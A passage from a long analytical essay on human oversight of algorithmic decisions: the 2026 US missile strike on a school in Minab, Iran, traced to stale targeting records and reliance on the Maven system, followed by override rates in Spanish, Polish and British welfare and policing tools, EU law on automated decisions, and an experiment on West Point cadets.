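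Asharq Al-Awsat's *قادة أميركيون تجاهلوا تحذيرات استخباراتية قبل ضربة أصابت مدرسة في إيران* relays CNN's findings that analysts had too many records to update and were still working through thousands of them when President Trump ordered the war. It also reports that senior Pentagon officials were pressing Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, to supply targets quickly. The analysts gave priority to moving targets and to sites that threatened American forces, such as missile positions. They left many fixed sites for later, including the base beside the school.

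This order of work makes sense for avoiding misses, because a missile launcher can leave in an hour while a building will still be at the same coordinates in ten years. But a building's use can change, and an accurate strike will then kill the wrong people. The analysts' priorities did more to protect the military against wasted missiles and American losses than to protect the people inside old buildings.

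It's also understandable that a commander might ignore the warnings. Suppose 1,000 fixed sites all carry the same warning, and 20 of them have passed into civilian use. A commander who ignores every warning will be right 98% of the time. The warning doesn't help identify the 20, because all 1,000 sites carry it, and people soon stop paying attention to a warning they can nearly always ignore without harm.

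But he could still find out which sites had changed. If comparing an old satellite image with a new one takes 15 minutes, checking all 1,000 sites would take 250 hours of work, or a little over three eight-hour days for ten analysts. Commanders who lacked three days could have left the unchecked buildings off the first day's list, since a naval base would still be there on the fourth day. This would have been a military disadvantage, because planners wanted to disable Iran's forces before they could respond. But it's hard to believe every building on the list was urgent enough to justify skipping a 15-minute check.

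### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The fullest account of the last days before the war comes from officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They said the strike resulted from many small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one.

In the final days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The demand left less time to finalise the target list. The Guard's naval division, which can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, was high on that list. The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. In past wars staff had needed hours to prepare such lists and weigh each target against the aims of the operation, but much of this took several minutes with Maven.

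Maven apparently ranked the site sensibly, given that it was recorded as a Guard naval facility near the Strait of Hormuz. Such a facility belongs near the top of a target list, and better ranking software would have placed it just as high or higher.

Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 a.m., at the start of the Iranian working week. Parents were hurrying to the school to take their children home when the missiles hit, according to The Washington Post. Bloomberg reports that two missiles struck the building and its grounds, while Just Security describes three strikes. At least six others hit the naval compound next door. The accuracy of those strikes is some evidence that the missiles went where officers had sent them and that the mistake was in the choice of coordinates.

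### What each stage left to the others

The label was correct when analysts first applied it, because the building was then part of the Guard's compound. People at later stages treated it as fact. According to The New York Times (2026), Centcom officers created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data. They could have made no mistakes in this step and still have aimed at a school.

The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It isn't clear why they expected this, but Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and a user might easily assume that it also checks them against one another.

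A Palantir spokesperson said that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. But they said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them, and an officer preparing a strike at Centcom has probably never read the contract.

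These staff believed that somebody, or something, had already checked the building, so they didn't check it themselves. This is different from trusting a machine's judgement over one's own, because they may have had no view about the building. They needed to know that nobody had compared the record with a recent picture, and general advice to be sceptical of AI wouldn't have helped them much.

Legal review also depended on the label. Military lawyers scrutinise Centcom's target list, and experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have been removed from it. As in Gaza, a lawyer working from the file could not easily have told that the label was wrong. The crew of a ship that launches a cruise missile can't see the target.

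Two further checks might have exposed the error. Former military officials told Albergotti that reviewers normally recheck fixed targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images of the site pixel by pixel. But a reviewer with only the old images would have seen nothing odd, and so would have had no reason to ask for the comparison that would have shown the new wall.

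American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, according to The Decoder, but it is unclear whether Centcom asked for it.

CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's because, if MIDB and MARS carried warnings about old records, it is unclear why Centcom staff had to rely on Maven to flag them. The warnings may not have appeared in Maven, so staff working there would have seen a record with no warning. Staff may instead have seen the warnings and assumed that whoever approved the target had dealt with them. The two sets of sources may also be describing different people, since the commanders who approve a target list are not the staff who assemble it.

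Blame depends partly on who saw a warning. Staff who never saw one made an honest mistake about their software, whereas a commander who saw one and went ahead took a risk with other people's lives. The public evidence doesn't yet show which happened, and both may have happened in the same strike.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. If so, the check that staff had expected was technically possible, though Maven did not have it in that form on 28 February. The new functions could save lives, but they could also make future officers less likely to check the intelligence themselves. Those officers would have better reason to trust Maven, though nobody outside the military knows how many stale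 records it still misses.

### The civilian harm staff who did not review the site

The Pentagon built up its civilian harm mitigation staff after the military misidentified the victims of its August 2021 drone strike in Kabul. It published an action plan the following year and hired about 166 people, according to Crootof's Lawfare essay *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that around 200 people were assigned to the work, including about 30 at a dedicated centre.

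Hegseth then dismantled most of these units. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut the staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20, and Centcom's team fell from ten people to one. Centcom later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

No member of the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials in the inquiry attributed this to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Restoring the other nine posts would have changed little if planners still hadn't shown the team the list.

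Such reviews were never mandatory, but they had become routine. If each review took half an hour, ten people could check 1,000 targets in a little over six working days, and one person would need about 62. Even the old team might have been too slow for a list that commanders finalised in a few days, unless it had started earlier or reviewed only sites with old records.

The officials did not claim that a review would have saved the school. If the team had relied on MIDB to identify the building, it would have found the same wrong label. But civilian harm staff also map a target's surroundings, and the school adjoined a naval base that the military planned to hit at least six times. Staff checking who lived and worked around the base would have had to consider the school as a neighbour rather than as a target. With a current map or photograph, they would have had a good chance of noticing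 the playground.

Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote in March that American targeting had improved in recent years, with several intelligence sources for each target, advisers on the civilian environment, and confirmation before approval that a target was lawful. It argued that the strike would suggest a breakdown in that process if officers had relied on old information or if changes had reduced oversight.

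The political argument has since moved to the cuts. In September 2026 Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that links the cuts to the school strike. DeCamp quotes its accusation that Hegseth dismantled the department's civilian protection system and removed its most senior military lawyers before the strike. The accusation comes from his political opponents in Congress, and the resolution doesn't show that any of those people would have seen the file.

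### The dispute over what caused the strike

Much early coverage blamed AI, and Claude in particular. On 18 March Albergotti reported in Semafor that former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human analysts instead. They said humans had missed the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school, or had failed to enter that information in the database. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than a human-led system.

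Bloomberg's later report on the 2019 note confirmed that his sources were right about the record. But an analyst did notice the school, so blaming "humans" in general is unfair to that analyst. The claim about AI is also weaker than it looks. A program that compares images would have flagged the wall if somebody had run it on this site. Centcom already used a lot of AI, and some of its staff seem to have believed it was already making such comparisons.

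The officials who spoke to Bloomberg don't blame AI alone either. They cite overreliance on it along with old intelligence, a compressed schedule and the loss of civilian harm staff. They took part in the inquiry, so they have more direct knowledge of the events than Albergotti's sources. But they said they could share only some of its findings, and readers can't tell what they left out or how much weight each cause gets in the unpublished report.

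CNN's sources place more responsibility on senior commanders. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, made a similar judgement under his own name, telling the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting posts. A commander who wanted a proper review in February 2026 might have struggled to find enough people trained to do it.

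Crootof, a law professor, thinks it hardly matters whether the targeting process used AI. In her view, the Pentagon chose targets in a deeply flawed way after discarding the practices it had developed to prevent such mistakes. She cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which attributed half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. This is the same type of error, in a war where Maven played little part. The research also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians, which supports her case that scrapping the reforms risked making the military less effective by its own standard.

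The Pentagon, which her headline contrasts with AI, chose to put Maven at the centre of targeting and to give it to staff who misunderstood what it checked. That would also be a flaw in the process. She acknowledges that AI can spread the effects of bad data faster and add unwarranted confidence, so she and Bloomberg's sources differ mostly in emphasis.

In *Kill Chain*, Kevin Baker blames the procedure as a whole. He borrows the term "friction" from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who used it for the errors and contradictions that upset every plan. Baker argues that people develop judgement by working through this friction, and that when an organisation cuts the time for decisions, the contradictions remain but staff stop noticing them. On this view, someone could have noticed in 2026 that a site labelled as naval had a painted playground, but the system left nobody enough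 time to consider the contradiction.

Baker's argument is weakest on the years before the war. Officials revalidated the site repeatedly between 2019 and 2026, without a deadline of 1,000 targets in a day, and still missed the school. Friction and spare time did not lead them to exercise the necessary judgement. Baker could reply that those reviews were already routine paperwork, which is probably true, but in that case speed cannot be the main explanation.

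Most of these accounts are compatible because they explain different things. Semafor's sources explain how the military came to have a wrong record. Bloomberg's and CNN's sources explain why commanders acted on it without checking, and Crootof and Baker explain why the institution made that likely.

If the record had been correct, the school would almost certainly have been taken off the target list. Without Maven, staff would have spent hours on work that took minutes, but a high-priority naval site that had passed every earlier review would probably have stayed on the list. If commanders had acted on the warnings and assigned someone to compare the images, the school would probably have survived, with or without Maven.

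The outdated record and the bypassed warnings therefore seem more important than Maven, if CNN's sources are right about the warnings. Maven would matter more if someone who would otherwise have checked the building relied on the software instead. The officials' general description of overreliance suggests this happened, but none of them has publicly identified a person who skipped a check on this site for that reason.

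### The UN finding and the American response

The United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike and another American attack on the same day amounted to war crimes. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

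"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Crootof points out that people are criminally liable for acts in war only if they acted wilfully, which leaves victims of accidents without a remedy. CNN's account would therefore be more damaging in law than a story about outdated software or a lost note, because a strike is harder to call a pure accident if the officer who approved it had a warning in front of him.

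Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours of the strike that it was not, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and on 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The government has still not publicly accepted responsibility. In July Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. He said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments might be AI-generated. Officials have repeated that the United States does not target civilians, but that does not rule out a failure to check the building.

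The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, describes a damage assessment with three stages. Staff finished the first two within a week and concluded that the United States was responsible. In the third, DIA analysts normally examine all the satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened. Three unnamed sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. They called this unprecedented after a notable strike.

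The motive they offered was that, a year earlier, a DIA assessment of this kind had contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director had later lost his job. A US official told Cohen instead that the inquiry under an officer from outside Centcom was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run together. One of the sources replied that they could have run together.

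Centcom let only a handful of officers see the inquiry's interviews while its forces were still bombing Iran. Commanders choosing the next targets could have used those interviews to find out which of their own assumptions had been wrong in Minab.

The investigating officer submitted a report to Centcom in April. The US official said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and involved several layers, which required further investigation. Admiral Cooper, the head of Centcom, promised transparency to Congress in May. But in October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon personnel that they planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's reporting, carried in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

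The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the inquiry's report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. For months, officials have described the inquiry as all but complete, but the Pentagon officially says it is ongoing, and the 30 days would not begin while it is.

Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News told NPR in October that Washington had not announced any compensation for the families, WBOI reported. On 22 November, almost three weeks after the elections, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), on the Russian news site 72news.ru, relayed an article from The Atlantic on how little the Pentagon had disclosed about the war. The Pentagon had still not named the causes of the Minab strike, and Trump was considering new strikes on Iran.

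## How often police, immigration and welfare officials overrule a score

Armies rarely publish how often their reviewers reject a target, so outsiders can't tell whether the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on a name was typical. Civil offices are easier to study. Figures exist for how often officials in Spain and Poland overruled a machine's label on a person, and the British government has released some of the documents that describe the procedure.

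### The Spanish police and VioGén

When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, Spanish police ask her a series of questions and enter her answers in a program called VioGén. It rates her risk of further abuse from none to extreme, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). San Martín Segura (2023) describes it as an actuarial algorithm, meaning that it estimates risk from statistics on past cases. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early stages, said that it gives more weight to the answers that research has linked most closely to repeated violence. He declined to disclose the exact formula, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

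The score largely determines the protection a woman receives, which ranges from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. Judges can also consider the score when she asks for a restraining order. An officer who thinks she is in more danger than the score suggests can raise it manually.

Spanish officials said that police accept Viogén's risk scores about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The same figure appears in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, an organisation that investigates the ethics of technology.

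These counts may not be independent. AlgorithmWatch traces the 95% to a study from 2014. Eticas had no access to the police databases, and its audit included only 31 interviews, according to Interior Ministry sources quoted in an elDiario.es article in the AI Incident Database. That is too few to establish what officers did in millions of assessments. The officials who spoke in 2024 may have had a newer count, but their number matches a figure that was already ten years old. This could be another case of circular reporting, so the 95% is best treated as a plausible figure from a single early study.

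According to the Interior Ministry, about 8% of women scored as negligible risk and 14% of those scored as low risk reported being harmed again. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, The New York Times found that 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk.

The score could still be informative even though it missed more than half of the deaths, depending on how many women receive low scores. Suppose 90% of all the women assessed are scored as negligible or low risk. The other 10% would then account for 43 of the 98 deaths, and a woman in this group would be about seven times as likely to be killed as a woman with a low score. The score would still miss most of the deaths because so many women have low scores. Women with high scores also received more protection, which presumably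 saved some of them, so the real difference in danger could be larger.

Of 100 women with low scores, about 14 will report more violence, and an officer has to guess which ones. Raising all 100 scores would use up protection that women in greater danger need. But the officer has met each woman and may have noticed something that the questions missed.

López Ossorio told the Australian broadcaster ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it greatly reduces bias in their judgement. That may be a good reason for them to override it rarely. Unlike the Israeli officers, a local policeman sometimes learns that he was wrong when the woman comes back to the station. But he may not hear about a woman who was attacked again and did not report it.

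Eticas interprets the same behaviour as leaving the decision to an algorithm. It also reports that 80% of the women it interviewed had problems with VioGén and that only 35% knew their own score. The ministry sources said the audit lacked academic rigour. Their criticism of the sample is fair, and Eticas acknowledges that it was not representative. But Eticas had offered repeatedly since 2018 to audit the system from the inside for free, which would have solved the problem, and the ministry had refused.

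In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme after questions about its effectiveness. The 95% figure and the figures for repeated violence are from before that overhaul.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, every Polish job centre had to use a computerised system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the values built into it. Staff interviewed each person at a computer. The system gave each item of information 0 to 8 points, and the total decided the person's group, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The questions sounded open but had fixed answers. HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers.

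Profile II, which covered 65% of the unemployed, gave access to the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. People in it could lose their entitlements if they didn't cooperate. The 2% in profile I could mostly get help only with finding a vacancy. The remaining 33%, in profile III, didn't have to look for work but had little access to help. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up there, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

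The computer's result was formally advice, and staff could assign a different profile. They did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the figure usually quoted, which comes from research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that it should be changed. It is therefore hard to read the fact that staff left the results alone as a sign of approval. The job centres did not necessarily think that individual profiles were wrong, since a tool can also be useless because it only tells staff what they already know.

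There are at least two other explanations. The first is that changing a profile often wouldn't have achieved much. In 2011, shortly before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received a place on any of these programmes. A clerk could argue for moving a woman from profile III to profile II and still have no training course to offer her.

The second is that the clerk also entered the answers. If he thought the computer would put someone in the wrong group, he could choose a different main obstacle from the list of 22 to get the profile he wanted. The records would then show that he had accepted the result. The official rate counts only open disagreement, so it could miss a lot of human judgement, good or bad.

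Poland scrapped its profiling system in 2019 for a different reason, after the Constitutional Tribunal found the procedure unlawful. The Commissioner for Human Rights had challenged the law in *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, arguing that it allowed the use of personal data without proper guarantees. The main objection was formal, that parliament should have specified in the statute which data the tool could use instead of leaving that to the government. The Tribunal agreed, and did not need to decide whether clerks who changed one profile in a hundred were exercising any oversight.

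### The Home Office's list of cases

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which immigration case a member of staff should work on next and what action to consider. Staff write rules that include or exclude cases under certain conditions, and the software applies them to the widest possible pool of records. Managers can narrow the results. A caseworker then receives a list in order of priority and accepts or rejects each recommendation. Unlike VioGén, which scores the danger a woman faces, IPIC doesn't give each migrant a risk score.

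This description comes from the Home Office's evidence in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's regulator for data protection and freedom of information. The Home Office said that IPIC doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or release someone on bail. It also said that it has no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones.

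Nobody has published IPIC's override rate. The Home Office checks the tool's data and rules once a year by taking a random sample. This check can show whether a rule works as its designers intended, but not whether caseworkers notice when it produces a bad recommendation. Even an override rate would not cover people whom the rules left off the list, since a caseworker can't reject a recommendation that the tool never made.

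The campaign group Privacy International spent a year making freedom of information requests about the tool. In *Automating the hostile environment*, the group argues that IPIC's design favours acceptance, mainly because officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. In August 2025 it complained to the ICO that migrants seemed to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review (Privacy International, 2025). The complaint drew on a solicitor's statement that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons.

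The year before, the ICO had accepted the Home Office's account of human review while deciding whether the department could keep parts of its documents secret. It read the documents and both sides' arguments but did not measure what caseworkers do with a list of recommendations. The person who had requested the documents also disputed how widely the Home Office used IPIC and asked why it regarded the tool as profiling with a significant effect on people. The Home Office told the ICO that no profiling was involved.

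IPIC was apparently still in use in October 2026, when the Open Rights Group included it in a report on AI in immigration control. The Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions and that the department plans to publish updated performance results for its tools, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

### What a written reason does to an unbiased official

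Suppose a caseworker thinks that wrongly accepting a recommendation is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, and would spend 30 minutes to avoid either mistake. If accepting and rejecting take the same effort, she should reject whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right.

Now suppose that a rejection requires six minutes of writing and an acceptance requires none. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *L* the cost of a mistake in minutes, and *c* the extra time a rejection takes. She should reject only if

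*pL* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *c*, which means *p* > ½ + *c*/2*L*.

With *c* at six and *L* at 30, she rejects a recommendation only if she is at least 60% sure that it is wrong, so she will approve some that she thinks are probably wrong. If the explanation takes 15 minutes, she needs to be 75% sure, and at 30 minutes she will never reject anything. She has no bias towards the machine in any of these cases.

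The effect depends on how much she thinks is at stake. If she would give five hours to avoid a mistake, six minutes of writing barely matters, and she rejects the score once she is 51% sure it is wrong. A form is therefore most likely to change decisions in an office that handles many cases that seem minor to the official, though they may not seem minor to the migrant.

Overruling a score takes time, and an official may also fear being blamed for rejecting a correct recommendation. In Spain, an officer who raises a score also commits colleagues to more protection work. Nicolas Spatola, a social psychologist, argues that productivity targets and pressure from superiors can make it rational for officials to rely on a machine even when they know it can be wrong. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, worries especially about tools that offices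 introduce to save time. The Home Office has no target for accepting recommendations, but it says one purpose of the programme that includes IPIC is to save staff time.

The released documents don't show that accepting a recommendation is always easier, even though Privacy International has identified extra work involved in rejecting one. The Home Office told the ICO that accepting a recommendation in IPIC doesn't carry out the action, because the caseworker still has to enter it in the main casework system. If that takes longer than rejecting the recommendation, a caseworker who is short of time has a reason to reject. Someone would have to time both processes from start to finish to find out which is quicker.

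Asking for explanations is also useful. If ten caseworkers reject the same kind of recommendation and write down why, a manager can correct the rule. Without explanations, a caseworker could refuse to act on some nationalities and not others, and nobody would notice. The problem arises when only caseworkers who reject a recommendation are asked to explain, and those who accept it are not.

In October 2024 the Home Office introduced another system, a border control platform called Helios, which left staff with almost no way to object to errors. Under the previous system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in people's records in real time. Border staff using Helios couldn't amend records themselves and had no dedicated way to report an error. Managers also told them not to include personal information in reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting,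 according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*.

In the first ten days of Helios, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer correct the records. A year later the Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system, and by March 2026 staff had used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents and get about 5,000 incorrect records removed. That is roughly 40 or 50 reports a day, compared with fewer than nine before. Many staff had probably noticed mistakes earlier but had no useful way to report them, though the number of errors may also have changed over the year. The Home Office acknowledged that some staff may not have known how to report mistakes. The small number of reports in 2024 was therefore poor evidence that the records were accurate.

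### Two offices with the same override rate

An override rate means little without knowing how many recommendations were wrong, as with the invented list of fighters. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong ones that officials reject | 45 | 25 |
| Correct ones that officials reject | 5 | 25 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
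| Mistakes left after review | 10 | 200 |

Officials in Office A cut the number of mistakes from 50 to ten. Officials in Office B correct 25 mistakes but add 25 of their own, so the total stays the same. Both offices accept 95% of recommendations, the rate reported for VioGén.

In 2017 the police in Durham, in northern England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers often followed it when they decided whether to charge someone or offer a place on a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but does not address the possibility that officers often followed the tool because it was usually right. It may have been bias, but showing that would require cases in which the tool was wrong and the officer had enough evidence to tell.

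The most direct way to find such cases is to give a random sample of files to experienced officials who can't see the score, let them take their time, and compare their conclusions with the original decisions. This method treats the experts' conclusions as correct, though they can be wrong too. An office could also slip files with known errors into the ordinary queue and count how many its reviewers catch.

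Outcomes can also help show whether officers were right to overrule a score, but researchers must interpret them carefully because the decision itself affects them. If an officer raises a woman's score, the police protect her and nobody attacks her, the raised score may look like a mistake in the statistics even though it saved her life. A simple count of what happened to women whose scores were raised would therefore make the officers who did best look wrong. Researchers would need to compare similar women whose scores were and were not raised, for instance because some officers raise scores more often than others.

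In a summary of its audit in the AI Incident Database, Eticas states that officers raise fewer scores when they feel overworked. The software's accuracy doesn't depend on officers' workload, so if the women who come in during busy weeks are similar to those who come in at other times, officers are either raising scores unnecessarily when they have time or missing danger when they don't. The police could find out which by comparing how often women whose scores weren't raised reported new violence after busy and quiet weeks. The evidence for this pattern is thin because it comes from Eticas's small sample, but the Interior Ministry has the records to check it.

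These comparisons also depend on somebody complaining or investigating when a decision is wrong. Eticas (2024) notes that organisations often deploy automated systems among vulnerable people first. A woman threatened by a former partner, a migrant facing removal and a man out of work for two years are all poorly placed to demand an audit.

### Judges who overrule often

American judges depart from risk scores much more freely. They are senior, hear lawyers argue the case, and are used to deciding for themselves. If the main problem with human review were that people never disagree with the machine, judges' disagreements should lead to better outcomes.

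Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), studied the effects of giving Virginia judges risk scores for felony sentencing. The scores influenced their decisions, with judges giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to rely on the scores less over time.

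Age was part of the explanation. Young defendants are more likely to reoffend, so they have high scores, but judges systematically treated them leniently. These departures from the score were poor predictions but may have been sensible sentences, because courts have long regarded the young as less blameworthy. The score predicted only reoffending, but the judge also had to decide what punishment someone deserved, so an auditor would be wrong to count every lenient sentence for a high-scoring 19-year-old as an error.

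In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions, where prediction matters more. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the decision is hard to check because nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The researchers therefore compared judges who were assigned similar cases but differed in how many defendants they released.

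In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

An office therefore can't improve its decisions just by persuading reviewers to overrule more often. Most of the bail judges would have made fewer mistakes if they had followed the recommendation, but replacing them all with the algorithm would have lost what the best tenth knew. The two studies cover particular American courts, and judges may behave differently from police officers or clerks. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer can improve on a score by learning something about the person that it leaves out. The officer in the invented targeting cell had no chance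 to do this, having seen a phone repairer's label but not his trade or his sister.

Laboratory experiments can test some of these explanations more cleanly, because the researcher knows which recommendations are wrong.

### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, but even then an organisation must usually offer safeguards such as human intervention and a chance to contest the result. A lender could seem to avoid these rules by having an employee approve what the software recommends, so European law has had to decide when human approval stops making any difference.

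The European Court of Justice addressed the problem in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and argued that its clients made the decisions.

The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant's protection would have a gap, because SCHUFA could say that it hadn't made the decision and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

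A low override rate matters more in this legal test than in judging the quality of a review. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal, which is strong evidence that the score decided the outcome, whether or not it was accurate. If a bank follows a highly accurate score 99% of the time, its customers may face few mistakes, but they are still entitled to the protections that apply to automated decisions.

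The ruling doesn't automatically apply to the systems described above. Police data in the EU come under a separate law with its own rule on automated decisions, and British courts aren't bound by a judgment that came after Brexit. The EDPS recommends a similar approach more widely, but as practical guidance, not as an interpretation of the law. It argues that where officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an office should presume that the process is automated and supervise it accordingly.

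Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

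These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as policing, migration and access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

Article 14 describes what a reviewer must be able to do but sets no minimum success rate. A police force could train its officers about automation bias and let them change scores, and they could still catch only one error in 20. The Act's list includes tools that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which fits VioGén well. But its definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their results and leaves out software that only applies rules written by people. Poland's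 point system would probably have fallen outside that definition, and a tool like IPIC might too, although the official who accepts or rejects the result has the same job either way. The Act also excludes military systems.

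## Experiments on people who judge with machine advice

Experimenters can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how often they follow it. Most have tested students or the general public, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment on 236 West Point cadets, who were training to be US Army officers. The cadets had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones with the help of an adviser. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same task.

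### The cadets and the aircraft

Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had ten or seven seconds to identify a partly obscured aircraft. In most of these rounds, an adviser recommended an answer after they had given theirs, and they could then change their minds.

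The adviser was either an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

The researchers counted it as automation bias when a cadet correctly answered "friendly", for example, and then switched to "enemy" because the algorithm recommended it. They counted only the five easier rounds, in which cadets could confirm their answers by checking the features against a guide. They left out the harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden and nobody could have checked the advice.

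| Easier rounds with advice from the algorithm | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

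But the public was bad at the task, getting 52% right in the practice rounds, about the same as tossing a coin, while the cadets got 77%. Somebody who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The statistical adjustment for practice scores should correct for part of this, but it can't show how the public would have acted if they had recognised aircraft as well as the cadets did.

The bottom row of the table, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, is harder to interpret. They conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but the figures seem to include people who were already right. The 702 members of the public played five easier rounds each, and about 45% of those rounds came with advice from an algorithm, which makes about 1,580 rounds. The percentages are based on 1,592, so they must cover nearly all of these rounds and not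 only those where the algorithm disagreed with the participant. A person who answered "friendly", heard the algorithm agree and kept her answer would then count as averse to algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. The row is therefore weak evidence of aversion.

### Training, or something else about cadets

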